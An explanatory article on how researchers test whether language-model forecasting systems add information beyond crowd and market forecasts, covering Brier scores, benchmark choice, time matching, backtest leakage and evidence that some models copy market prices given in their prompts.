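# Measuring whether AI forecasts add information beyond the human crowd forecast

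## Accuracy and added information are different things

Forecasting research collects predictions about events whose outcomes are not yet known, such as an election or a central bank's next interest-rate decision, and scores them once the outcomes are known. Until recently the forecasters were people or statistical models. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now take part as well, and by late 2026 the best systems built on them forecast about as accurately as the best people. A model can reach that accuracy by working out how events are likely to go, or by repeating what people already expect, because people's pooled expectations are good forecasts. To tell the two apart, researchers measure *added information*, which is how much a model's forecast helps somebody who already has the crowd's forecast to predict the outcome.

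### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). The question being forecast has a deadline and written criteria for deciding the answer. One question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for example, was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. After the deadline, the question resolves to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

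Nobody can mark a single forecast of 70% right or wrong, so researchers average a penalty over many questions. The usual penalty is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability for question i, yᵢ is the outcome (0 or 1) and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a chance q of happening, the expected score for the forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The term q(1 − q) is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q, so the best strategy is to state the probability one believes.

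A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

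### Crowd forecasts

A crowd forecast is a single probability that summarises many people's views. The simplest kind is a poll median, the middle answer from a group of people. Metaculus publishes the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes it as "extremely difficult to beat consistently over time". This is the platform's judgement of its own product, but other evidence also suggests that pooled forecasts are hard to beat.

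A superforecaster median pools forecasts from a more select group. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s, and reported in 2005 that they had done barely better than chance. In a later book, he and Dan Gardner described superforecasters, a small set of people who were good at forecasting.

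The third kind is the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A contract that trades at 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70%. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. *The knowability of the future*, a study of about one million resolved contracts on four platforms, found that these prices were highly calibrated. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the published study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

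Well-calibrated forecasts can still be improved. Suppose a market prices a hundred events at 70% and seventy of them happen. The prices are perfectly calibrated, but a forecaster who could identify in advance some of the thirty events that won't happen would know something the prices do not reflect.

### Forecasting systems that run on language models

The simplest forecasting system uses a single prompt. Metaculus runs dozens of house bots this way to compare models. Each bot gives its model the question, the resolution criteria and a summary of recent news. The model must then write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "no" and "yes" before giving a probability.

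Specialised systems add more steps around the model. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the system from the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves current material and filters it for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number. Both designs depend heavily on retrieved text, and news coverage of an upcoming event often includes the odds and commentators' expectations.

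### What it means to add information

Let C be the crowd's forecast for a question, M the model's forecast and Y the outcome. The model adds information beyond the crowd if the outcome still depends on M once C is fixed:

P(Y = 1 | C, M) ≠ P(Y = 1 | C)

One can test whether a model adds information by taking all the questions on which the crowd said 50% and checking whether events the model gave high probabilities happened more often than events it gave low ones. If they did, the model's forecast is useful even to someone who already has the crowd's.

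A model can add information to the market price without being more accurate than it. Suppose ten questions all have a market price of 50%. Model A answers 50% every time. Model B answers 90% or 10% every time and is on the right side of 50% on seven of the ten questions. Model B's squared error is 0.01 on each of those seven and 0.81 on each of the other three, for a total of 2.50. Model A's squared error is 0.25 on every question, which also totals 2.50.

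| Forecast | Probability given to what happened (seven questions) | Probability given to what happened (three questions) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Model B | 90% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Average of price and A | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Average of price and B | 70% | 30% | 0.21 |

On accuracy the market and both models tie. Averaging A with the price changes nothing, because A's forecast is the price. Averaging B with the price brings the score down to 0.21. Model B knows something about these events and is far too sure of it: it is 90% confident and right 70% of the time. The average pulls its forecasts back to 70% and 30%, which match its actual hit rate. (Ten questions would not be enough to establish this in real life, since a coin does at least as well as seven out of ten about 17% of the time. The example treats seven in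 ten as B's long-run rate.)

A model can be less accurate than the crowd and still add information. If B had answered 95% and 5%, it would have scored about 0.27, worse than the price, but its average with the price would still have scored 0.21. A model can also be more accurate than the crowd without adding information. Suppose a crowd says 60% about events that happen 80% of the time, and a model turns each 60% into 80%. The model scores 0.16 and the crowd 0.20, but the model has only corrected the crowd's calibration. It adds no information in the sense defined above, because anyone who has the crowd's number can work out the model's.

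In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) define *replacement advantage* as the improvement in Brier score from using the model's forecast instead of the existing one. They define *combination value* as the largest improvement available from shifting each existing forecast by the same fraction of its gap to the model's. They measured both on 4,974 resolved questions. The existing forecasts came from markets or forecasting crowds, except for about a tenth that came from a statistical model. Four freely downloadable language models answered the questions without web search or access to the existing forecasts.

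The models were poor replacements for the existing forecast. The best of them scored 0.0946, about 25% worse than the existing forecast's 0.0757 after a correction for calibration. But a weighted pool of the existing forecast and all four models scored 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35%. The gain is small and comes from a backtest, which uses questions whose answers are already known, so the models' training data may have included some outcomes despite precautions. The gain was similar on a separate set of 1,173 later questions, but the confidence interval included zero.

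*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a stronger system. On heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than either alone.

### Where accuracy stands in late 2026

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from time series such as share prices or conflict counts. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the leading system, Cassi's, and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the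 superforecaster median on market questions.

By the autumn, Harford put superforecasters at 68.9 on the benchmark's index, the best AI systems at 68.8 and ordinary people at 62.8. A perfect forecaster scores 100 on this index, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

The comparison behind these numbers relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, because the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since. The Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which is not how they normally operate. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company and has a stake in the answer, but its objection is fair.

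Metaculus's tournament series, FutureEval, avoids the problem by putting people and bots on the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero means a draw. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points. The professionals still have an edge as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot.

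Other observers have reached similar conclusions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, withdrew an earlier verdict that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that specialised systems equal or beat top people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind.

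### Why parity leaves the question open

An average score reduces a forecaster's record to one number, so it doesn't show how two forecasters compare on each question. Two with the same average may have agreed on every question, like Model A and the price, or disagreed on all of them, like Model B and the price.

The spring 2026 round of FutureEval shows that two teams can score about the same while disagreeing a good deal in their forecasts. The bot team finished only 1.25 points behind the professionals over 99 questions. Metaculus reported that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the totals were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Finding out whether a blend of the two teams' forecasts would have beaten the professionals alone requires a separate calculation.

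Whether a system can see human forecasts also matters. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them, although a bot that searches the web may still find market odds on the same event. ForecastBench shows its forecasters a market price, so a system could score fairly well on market questions by repeating that price. Good Judgment complains that nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or are "aggregating market prices with extra steps".

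That leaves two hypotheses about how a model comes to match the crowd. In the first, *independent modelling of events*, the system gathers evidence about the event itself, such as base rates, official documents and the positions of the people involved, and derives a probability from it. de Neufville gives the example of a question for which Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents of Ethiopia's election board, a source that few casual forecasters would have opened.

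The other hypothesis is *repetition of prevailing expectations*, in which the system picks up what people already think from a price in its prompt, odds in the news or commentary in its training data, and restates it with small changes. There is evidence for this too. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models whose prompts included market data mostly stayed close to the market. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. In its rationale for one meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

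A model may partly repeat the crowd and partly model events independently, but the two should look different in the data. If a model only repeats the crowd, then among questions with the same crowd forecast, the differences between its forecasts are noise and won't track the outcomes. If it models events independently, those differences should track the outcomes to some degree, unless the crowd has already made full use of the same evidence, in which case the model adds nothing. A model that only repeats the crowd can still seem to add a lot if it has read more recent odds than the crowd forecast the researcher compares it with.

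## Choosing the crowd forecast and the moment of comparison

A weak crowd forecast, like an outdated one, can make a model seem to add information. Suppose fifty members of the public answer a survey and put a candidate's chances at 50%, while a betting market puts them at 80%. A model that copies the market's 80% would add a lot of information to the survey forecast, even though it adds none to the market's.

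### How strong the crowd forecast is

Some studies use no crowd forecast. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question and could not search. The benchmark was a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes". On the more recent half of the questions, four Claude models did better than this benchmark, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192 against about 0.216. The models could therefore tell likely events from unlikely ones to some extent, but market prices can also do this, so the result doesn't show whether the models add information beyond the price. Li and colleagues list the missing comparison with prices as a limitation.

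A one-off survey is a low bar too. ForecastBench surveyed the public in 2024 and collected about 49 answers per question, along with about eight from superforecasters. The researchers behind *AIA Forecaster* set several benchmarks side by side, with these Brier scores:

| Forecast | 498 ForecastBench questions | The 76 of them that came from forecasting platforms | 1,610 forecasts on heavily traded markets |
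|---|---|---|---|
| Public survey median | 0.145 | 0.104 | – |
| Market price | – | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.111 | 0.074 | – |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.132 |
| AIA system | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.126 |

On the 498 questions, o3 comfortably beats the public but loses to the superforecasters, so a researcher could report either result from the same forecasts. The AIA system beats the market price on the 76 platform questions, though by less when its prompt leaves the price out (0.085), and loses to it on heavily traded markets. How a researcher pools the answers also matters. The mean of the public's answers scored 0.159 on the 498 questions, noticeably worse than the median.

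A community median such as Metaculus's is usually a stronger benchmark than a survey, because forecasters can revise their forecasts, react to news and see what others think. The median takes time to become strong, though, because in the first day or two after a question opens it may rest on a few people's initial guesses.

Prediction markets vary in the same way. On Manifold, people bet with play money. Some research has found play-money prices about as well calibrated as real-money ones, so the currency may matter less than the amount of trading. The person who creates a Manifold market sets its opening price, which is 50% by default, so until somebody bets, the price reflects at most the creator's guess. A liquid market, where there is enough trading that people soon bet against a wrong price, is much harder to improve on. For the last column of the table, the AIA researchers kept only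 markets that had been open for at least a week, with at least 5,000 contracts traded.

Even busy real-money markets make predictable errors. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), an analysis of 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, found that prices on political questions are persistently too close to 50%, while prices on short-term weather questions are too far from it. A model could beat the political prices just by moving them further from 50%, without adding information.

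### Matching the time of the two forecasts

The model must not have access to news published after the crowd price was recorded. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, and the market price for a release before the end of the year jumped to between 95% and 99%. Suppose the price had been 60% the day before. A model that read the announcement and answered 97% would get a Brier score of 0.001 when the event happened, compared with 0.16 for the old price. The model would seem to add much information, but traders had the same information after the announcement. ForecastBench has this kind of gap because it records its prices about ten days before forecasts are due.

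Comparing a model's forecast with a market's closing price from months later makes the model look worse than it is. That price reflects everything traders learned before the close, so the comparison mostly measures the value of the later news.

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, built a backtest that compares a model's forecast with the Polymarket price on the same date. They stored about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, and the model searches this archive with a tool that returns only items older than the forecast date. *TimeSeek* (2026) also uses the market price at the moment of the forecast.

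Even when the forecasts are matched in time, the choice of questions can make the market price a weaker benchmark. In the pool Ye and colleagues drew from, 83% of markets had resolved "no". They selected 216 with a nearly even split, so that a model could not do well by always answering "no". This is reasonable for their main purpose of comparing models with and without the archive, but it leaves the prices poorly calibrated. If a researcher balances such a pool by discarding "no" markets at random, events priced at 20% will happen about 55% of the time in the remaining markets. A model that hedges towards 50% would then appear to add information that the price lacked. Ye and colleagues also kept only markets for which the archive held strong evidence, judged by whether it supported the actual outcome, which favours any system that reads the archive.

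### Fifteen models against Manifold prices

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, July 2026) provides the most direct comparison of models with time-matched prices. Douven collected 208 Manifold questions that resolved between June 2024 and March 2026 and attracted at least 75 traders each. Fifteen models, from small downloadable ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave a probability for each question. The prompt told them to think briefly and rely on their training knowledge without searching.

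The closing prices scored 0.098 and the average of the fifteen models' forecasts scored 0.266, about 2.7 times as much. To remove the market's advantage of later news, Douven looked up the last price before each model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Every model still did worse than the market, with Brier scores 1.61 to 2.64 times as high. The mean ratio was 1.95. These are five of the fifteen:

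| Model | Training cutoff | Questions already resolved by then | Model's Brier score | Market's Brier score at the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | March 2023 | 0 | 0.413 | 0.230 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | September 2024 | 27 | 0.328 | 0.204 | 1.61 |
| DeepSeek-chat | November 2024 | 44 | 0.361 | 0.165 | 2.19 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | January 2025 | 91 | 0.377 | 0.143 | 2.64 |
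| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 156 | 0.273 | 0.132 | 2.06 |

The matching is imperfect. For the four models with the earliest cutoffs, about 55 of the 208 markets had no bets before the cutoff, so Douven used the opening price. The market's creator may have set that price after the cutoff, with knowledge the model could not have had. Excluding every market that might have this problem changed the range only slightly, to between 1.40 and 2.68.

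Late cutoffs cause a bigger problem. If a question had already resolved by the cutoff, the last price before the cutoff is the closing price, and the model may have read the answer in training. Three quarters of the questions had resolved by Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff, so much of that comparison is between the model's memory and the market's final price. The eight models for which at most 27 questions had resolved have ratios between 1.61 and 1.91, and all the ratios above 2 belong to the other seven. The lower range is the better estimate of how far these models trail the market when both are actually forecasting.

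These results seem to conflict with the earlier *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), which compared twelve models with 925 human forecasters on 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The models' median scored 0.20 and the human median 0.19, with no significant difference. Douven attributes the similar scores to the choice of human benchmark. In this account, the tournament forecast was a set of one-time answers from volunteers, much like the models' own answers, while a market price comes from traders who choose what to bet on, react to one another and keep updating.

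The models matched the running median of the Metaculus community's forecasts, but Schoenegger and colleagues recorded that median within about two days of each question opening, while the crowd was still forming. For 15 of the 31 questions, forecasters could not yet see what the others had said. For a second experiment, the team recorded the medians later, after Metaculus had revealed them, and describes these as more accurate.

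The small sample also matters. Schoenegger and colleagues also tested for equivalence, counting any difference below 0.081 as negligible. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2024), in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, objected that this margin would make superforecasters (0.146) equivalent to the pooled users of a public forecasting site (0.195).

The ban on searching limits how far Douven's result applies to current forecasting systems. Without search, a model has to forecast events a year or more after its information ends, and all fifteen models scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. In *AIA Forecaster*, turning search off in a test on current questions worsened the system's score from 0.100 to 0.361. Douven's design therefore measures how well models extrapolate from memory. It also measures only accuracy, because Douven didn't combine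 the models' forecasts with the prices. Models without search may still add a little information, as the small pooling gain in Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji's study suggests.

### Leakage in backtests

Letting the model search brings back the risk that it will find the answer. This is a form of leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model through its training data or its searches. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways leakage happens.

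A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. A researcher running a backtest in 2025 might include a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, because the answer is known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used data set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

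Search engines can also leak later information, because they date pages unreliably. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page that mentioned the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo winning the Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October. The ranking of results can leak information even when every page is correctly dated. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

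Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, but when the prompt gave it a cutoff of November, it gave the date of Joe Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping, 15 November. It may have guessed, since in October the press was already discussing a November visit. A model's release date is a safer limit.

Leakage is especially damaging to tests of added information, for a reason that Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work out. Let H be the forecast the model would have made honestly, and suppose a leak moves it a fraction w of the way towards the outcome Y. The remaining error is (1 − w)(H − Y), so the leak lowers the squared error by

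(H − Y)² × w(2 − w)

With w = 0.3, a faint leak, the squared error falls by 51%. If the event happened, that saves only 0.005 when the honest forecast was 90%, but 0.33 when it was 20%. The leak helps most when the outcome was a surprise, and the crowd usually got those questions wrong. A leaking model therefore corrects the crowd most where the crowd was furthest off, just as a model with real added information would.

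Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of one model on the same news-style documents about 988 questions, except that only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The model had been uncertain about the 988 questions, so the effect would be smaller on a typical set, but a little leakage would still be enough to produce a gain as large as the 0.0025 that Tiwari and colleagues found from pooling.

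Such leaks are hard to rule out afterwards. A common check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, but a model can fail it without a leak. Models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff, so they do better on earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this check to five recent models, using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four failed, although none could have seen an outcome in training. Zhang and Stadie's own methods compare a model with a clean one or look for a sudden jump at the cutoff. They found one such jump, for GPT-5.5, but on current models these methods can reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more.

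The AIA researchers audited their system's searches by having a language model flag results that revealed information from after the search's cutoff date. They then checked 502 of the model's verdicts by hand and found that it had caught 16 of 25 real leaks and raised 65 false alarms. The model flagged 236 of 4,411 results, which implies a leak rate of about 1.65% after correction for false alarms and misses. In one leak, a search with a cutoff of July 2024 returned a share price from July 2025 because the finance page had a live price display.

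They then estimated the damage on ForecastBench. Removing everything the checker had flagged raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In what they call the worst case, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags, which raised the score to 0.1166, a change they put at 0.55%. This is good evidence that leakage did not produce the system's average accuracy on ForecastBench. The second test is not a true worst case, because questions with fewer than five flags kept their forecasts and the checker had missed about a third of the leaks in the hand-checked sample. Neither test covers the heavily traded markets, which provide the evidence that the system adds information.

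The same researchers found a badly misleading backtest result on those markets. OpenAI's downloadable model OSS-120b scored 0.1076, better than the market's 0.1106, but 17% of its searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. Other models with the same search tools exploited the leaks much less, so a low leakage rate for one model doesn't mean that another model's rate is also low.

### Live tests and what they can detect

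A live test removes this problem because outcomes that haven't happened yet can't leak. In August 2025 the AIA researchers ran their system every night for a week on open, heavily traded markets. They left market prices out of the prompt and blocked the main prediction-market sites. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111.

This is encouraging, since the system had trailed the price in the backtest on similar markets, but 64 questions are too few to show which is more accurate. A single contract priced at 90% that resolves "no" adds 0.81/64, or about 0.013, to the market's average score, which is more than the gap between the two scores. The markets also closed within days of the forecast, so the result provides little evidence about longer-range questions.

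To get a larger sample, the researchers also scored forecasts on 1,750 markets that were still open. With no outcomes to use, they put the market price in the outcome's place:

(1/N) Σ (Mᵢ − Cᵢ)²

Here M is the model's forecast and C is the market price. The system scored 0.0522 with search and 0.0910 without it. The researchers took this as further evidence that search helps, reasoning that market prices are good forecasts. They also noted that even a perfectly skilled forecaster would score well above zero.

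This measure cannot detect added information, because it penalises every departure from the price, whether or not the departure is justified. Take an event that the market prices at 50% and whose real chance is 80%:

| Model's forecast | Score against the price | Expected Brier score once the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.52 |

If forecasts are scored by their distance from the crowd's forecast, a model that copies the market price gets a perfect score but adds no information. A well-informed model and a badly mistaken one tie if their forecasts are equally far from the price. Paleka and colleagues raise a similar concern about ForecastBench, which used the crowd's forecast as the standard for questions that had not yet resolved.

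The square root of 0.0522 is about 0.23, so the AIA system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 23 percentage points. The system was clearly not just copying the price, but only the outcomes can show whether its departures were right. Its forecasts may have been closer to the price with search because it found the same news as the traders, or because it found the traders' odds quoted in news stories, which blocking the market sites would not prevent.

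## Checking whether the model has seen and repeated the crowd forecast

Blocking prediction-market sites stops a model from reading prices there, but crowd opinion can also reach it through its prompt, news coverage and training data. Researchers can restrict each route, but every restriction leaves gaps. The most informative check on copying is to have the model answer the same questions with and without the crowd's forecast.

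### How crowd opinion reaches a model

A model can see the crowd forecast most directly in its prompt. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ForecastBench in 2025 left the market price out of prompts for market questions on its Baseline leaderboard, which is for models without tools. It included the price on its Tournament leaderboard, where developers may add search, extra training or anything else.

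Leaving the price out is easy, but the wording of a question can still hint at what people expect. Someone who asks whether inflation will exceed 3% probably chose a figure close to the prevailing forecast.

A price can also enter after the model has answered. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a system that forecasts each question five times and averages the answers as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). When the five runs disagree, a formula can pull their average towards the crowd's price:

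log-odds of final forecast = α × (average log-odds of the runs) + (1 − α) × (log-odds of the price)

The weight α is 1 when the runs agree and can fall as they diverge. With α = 0.5, runs that average 60% and a price of 20% produce a final forecast of 38%. When the prompts already included the price, Murphy's tuning procedure set α to 1, so the formula had no effect. Other systems may rely more on such a step. Murphy lists Cassi's ForecastBench entry as "ensemble+crowd-adj", which suggests an adjustment based on the crowd. A researcher who wants to keep the price out of the forecast therefore has to check these later steps as well as the prompt.

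A model that can search may find the market itself. *AIA Forecaster* blocked the largest prediction markets, but this leaves smaller markets, bookmakers and social-media posts that quote a price. Murphy's system blocks links that appear in the question and might reveal the outcome, such as one to a Manifold market on the world chess championship. It screens other search results only for information from after the forecast date, so an article that quotes odds from the week before that date can get through. Bastani and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because more capable models may look up prediction markets without being told to.

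News is harder to control because it mixes evidence with expectations. A researcher could have a second model delete odds and pundits' predictions before the forecasting model reads the text. Murphy's date filter gives some idea of how well this might work. It is a language model that drops search results describing events after the forecast date. Another model re-checked 2,272 results and judged that the filter had caught 320 of the 341 it should have dropped, but had also thrown out 577 of the 1,931 acceptable ones.

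Expectations would be harder to filter out, since a phrase such as "the clear favourite" conveys the odds without a number. Polls are also hard to filter, because a survey of how people intend to vote is evidence that any good forecaster would use, while a survey of who people think will win is a crowd forecast. Murphy's system does not separate evidence from expectations, and its instructions for summarising search results call for "named-source expert opinions".

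Models also learn from other people's predictions in their training data. The usual precaution against leakage is to ask only about events after the training cutoff, which keeps out the answers but not earlier predictions. For example, one ForecastBench question, taken from Manifold, is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. No model can have learned the answer in training, but a large collection of web text will contain years of argument about it. Questions on newly emerged topics reduce this exposure, though a model may still have been trained on predictions about similar events.

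The strictest control is to use questions that have no public forecast. Murphy tested the system on 113 questions from a Metaculus bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The data set contains no crowd estimate for these questions. The system scored 0.162 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.133 with Kimi K2.5, a downloadable Chinese model. Both scores are well below the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would score, so the system could forecast to some extent without a crowd forecast to copy.

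Without a crowd forecast, researchers have nothing to measure added information against, so they have to collect one privately, as Metaculus does when it hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots. Even then, related forecasts may be public. For example, ForecastBench has a question about the interest rate on six-month US Treasury bills. The question comes from a data series and has no prediction-market price attached, but bond prices and analysts' reports already reflect what people expect the rate to do.

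### GPT-4.5's copied forecasts

The clearest case of copying comes from ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best score of any language model on market questions, which was surprising because several newer models had joined the benchmark since its release that February. Bastani and colleagues compared GPT-4.5's forecasts with the market prices in its prompts and found a correlation of 0.994. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was 0.5 percentage points.

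Other models also copied the market price, as GPT-4.5 did, and this hid how fast models were improving. The best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year with the price in the prompt and by 0.036 a year without it. An older model that copies an accurate price already scores well, which leaves newer models less room to do better.

Bastani and colleagues point out that a model could have done better by looking up the current price and copying that, since the price in the prompt was already days old.

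### Why correlation is not enough

A correlation of 0.994 looks conclusive, but a high correlation can arise without copying. Many forecasting questions have fairly obvious answers, and two people who have never met will both give low probabilities to the far-fetched events and high ones to the near-certain events. Suppose the probabilities that the evidence supports vary across questions with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Suppose also that the model and the crowd each miss those probabilities by independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between their forecasts is then

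0.35² / (0.35² + 0.05²) = 0.98

although neither has seen the other's forecast.

Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.994 would require each forecast to have errors of about 2.7 points. The median difference between the two forecasts would be about 2.6 points, five times the difference for GPT-4.5. The small median difference and the exact matches are therefore better evidence of copying than the correlation. Since the prices were also in the prompt, GPT-4.5 almost certainly used them.

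Correlation can also miss copying, because a model that copies each price and adds random noise could have a correlation low enough to seem independent. Measuring the distance from the price can miss it too. If a model moves every price halfway towards 50%, many of its forecasts will be far from the market's, even though it has used only the price and its correlation with the price is exactly 1.

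To separate copying from independent agreement, a researcher can run the same model on the same questions and change only whether the prompt includes the market price. Suppose the price is 70%, and the model answers 40% without it and 67% with it. Showing the price has moved the forecast 27 of the 30 points towards the market. If the model answers 68% both times, its agreement with the market does not come from the prompt, although it may come from the news or from training data.

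Each version needs more than one run because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Murphy analysed the variation in scores across 12 versions of the system and found that 62% came from differences between questions and only 2.7% from differences between versions. Murphy attributes the remaining 35% to differences between repeated runs.

### AIA's test of price and search

The researchers behind *AIA Forecaster* tested their system with and without the price, and with and without search, on the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from forecasting platforms. The Brier scores were:

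| | Without price | With price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the model was more accurate when it saw the price, but still less accurate than the price itself. It must have departed from the price on some questions, and on balance those departures reduced its accuracy.

The score of 0.085, for search without the price, is the most direct evidence on whether the system's forecasts are independent of the market. The system did somewhat better than the market even though its prompt contained no price and it could not open the main market sites. But a single surprising outcome among 76 questions could account for the lead, and the system may have read news that came out after the price was recorded.

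The table also suggests that search mostly supplied different information from the price, rather than simply finding the odds in news stories. Showing the price improved the score by 0.010 with search, nearly as much as the 0.013 without it. If search had already found the odds, adding the price should have changed little. This evidence is limited because it comes from only 76 questions.

Search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, so the price only slightly reduced the benefit of search. The researchers instead write that access to the price "strongly mitigated" the effect of search, because the price alone closed about 42% of the gap between the versions with and without search. That figure shows that the price can partly substitute for search, but not that search matters much less once the model has the price.

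### Murphy's test on five models

Murphy ran a larger test on 200 market questions from two ForecastBench rounds in October and November 2025. Five models answered the questions in two ways, from a single prompt and as part of the full system, which adds search and repeated runs. Murphy reports the results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). The equivalent Brier scores are:

| Model | Single prompt, without price | Single prompt, with price | Full system, without price | Full system, with price |
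|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.053 | 0.029 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.091 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5 | 0.074 | 0.035 | 0.058 | 0.036 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.039 |

The price alone scored 0.034. (The two full-system scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro leave out the final calibration step.)

The single-prompt results show that giving models the market price can hide how well they forecast without it. Only about 12% of these questions resolved "yes", so a forecaster who answered 12% every time would have scored about 0.11. Without the price, GPT-5 clearly beat that score, three other models beat it slightly and Gemini Flash did worse. With the price, all five scored close to the market and none was noticeably better. Almost all of the models' apparent skill depended on seeing the price, though these scores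 don't prove that they repeated it on each question.

With search, the models did much better on their own, scoring between 0.043 and 0.067 without the price. These scores were far better than that of a constant 12% forecast but still worse than the market's. When given the price, the two Gemini models and Kimi scored better than the market, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet scored slightly worse. Even the best result is uncertain, because in Murphy's main comparison the calibrated version of the Gemini 3.1 Pro system beat the price by a margin that could be due to chance.

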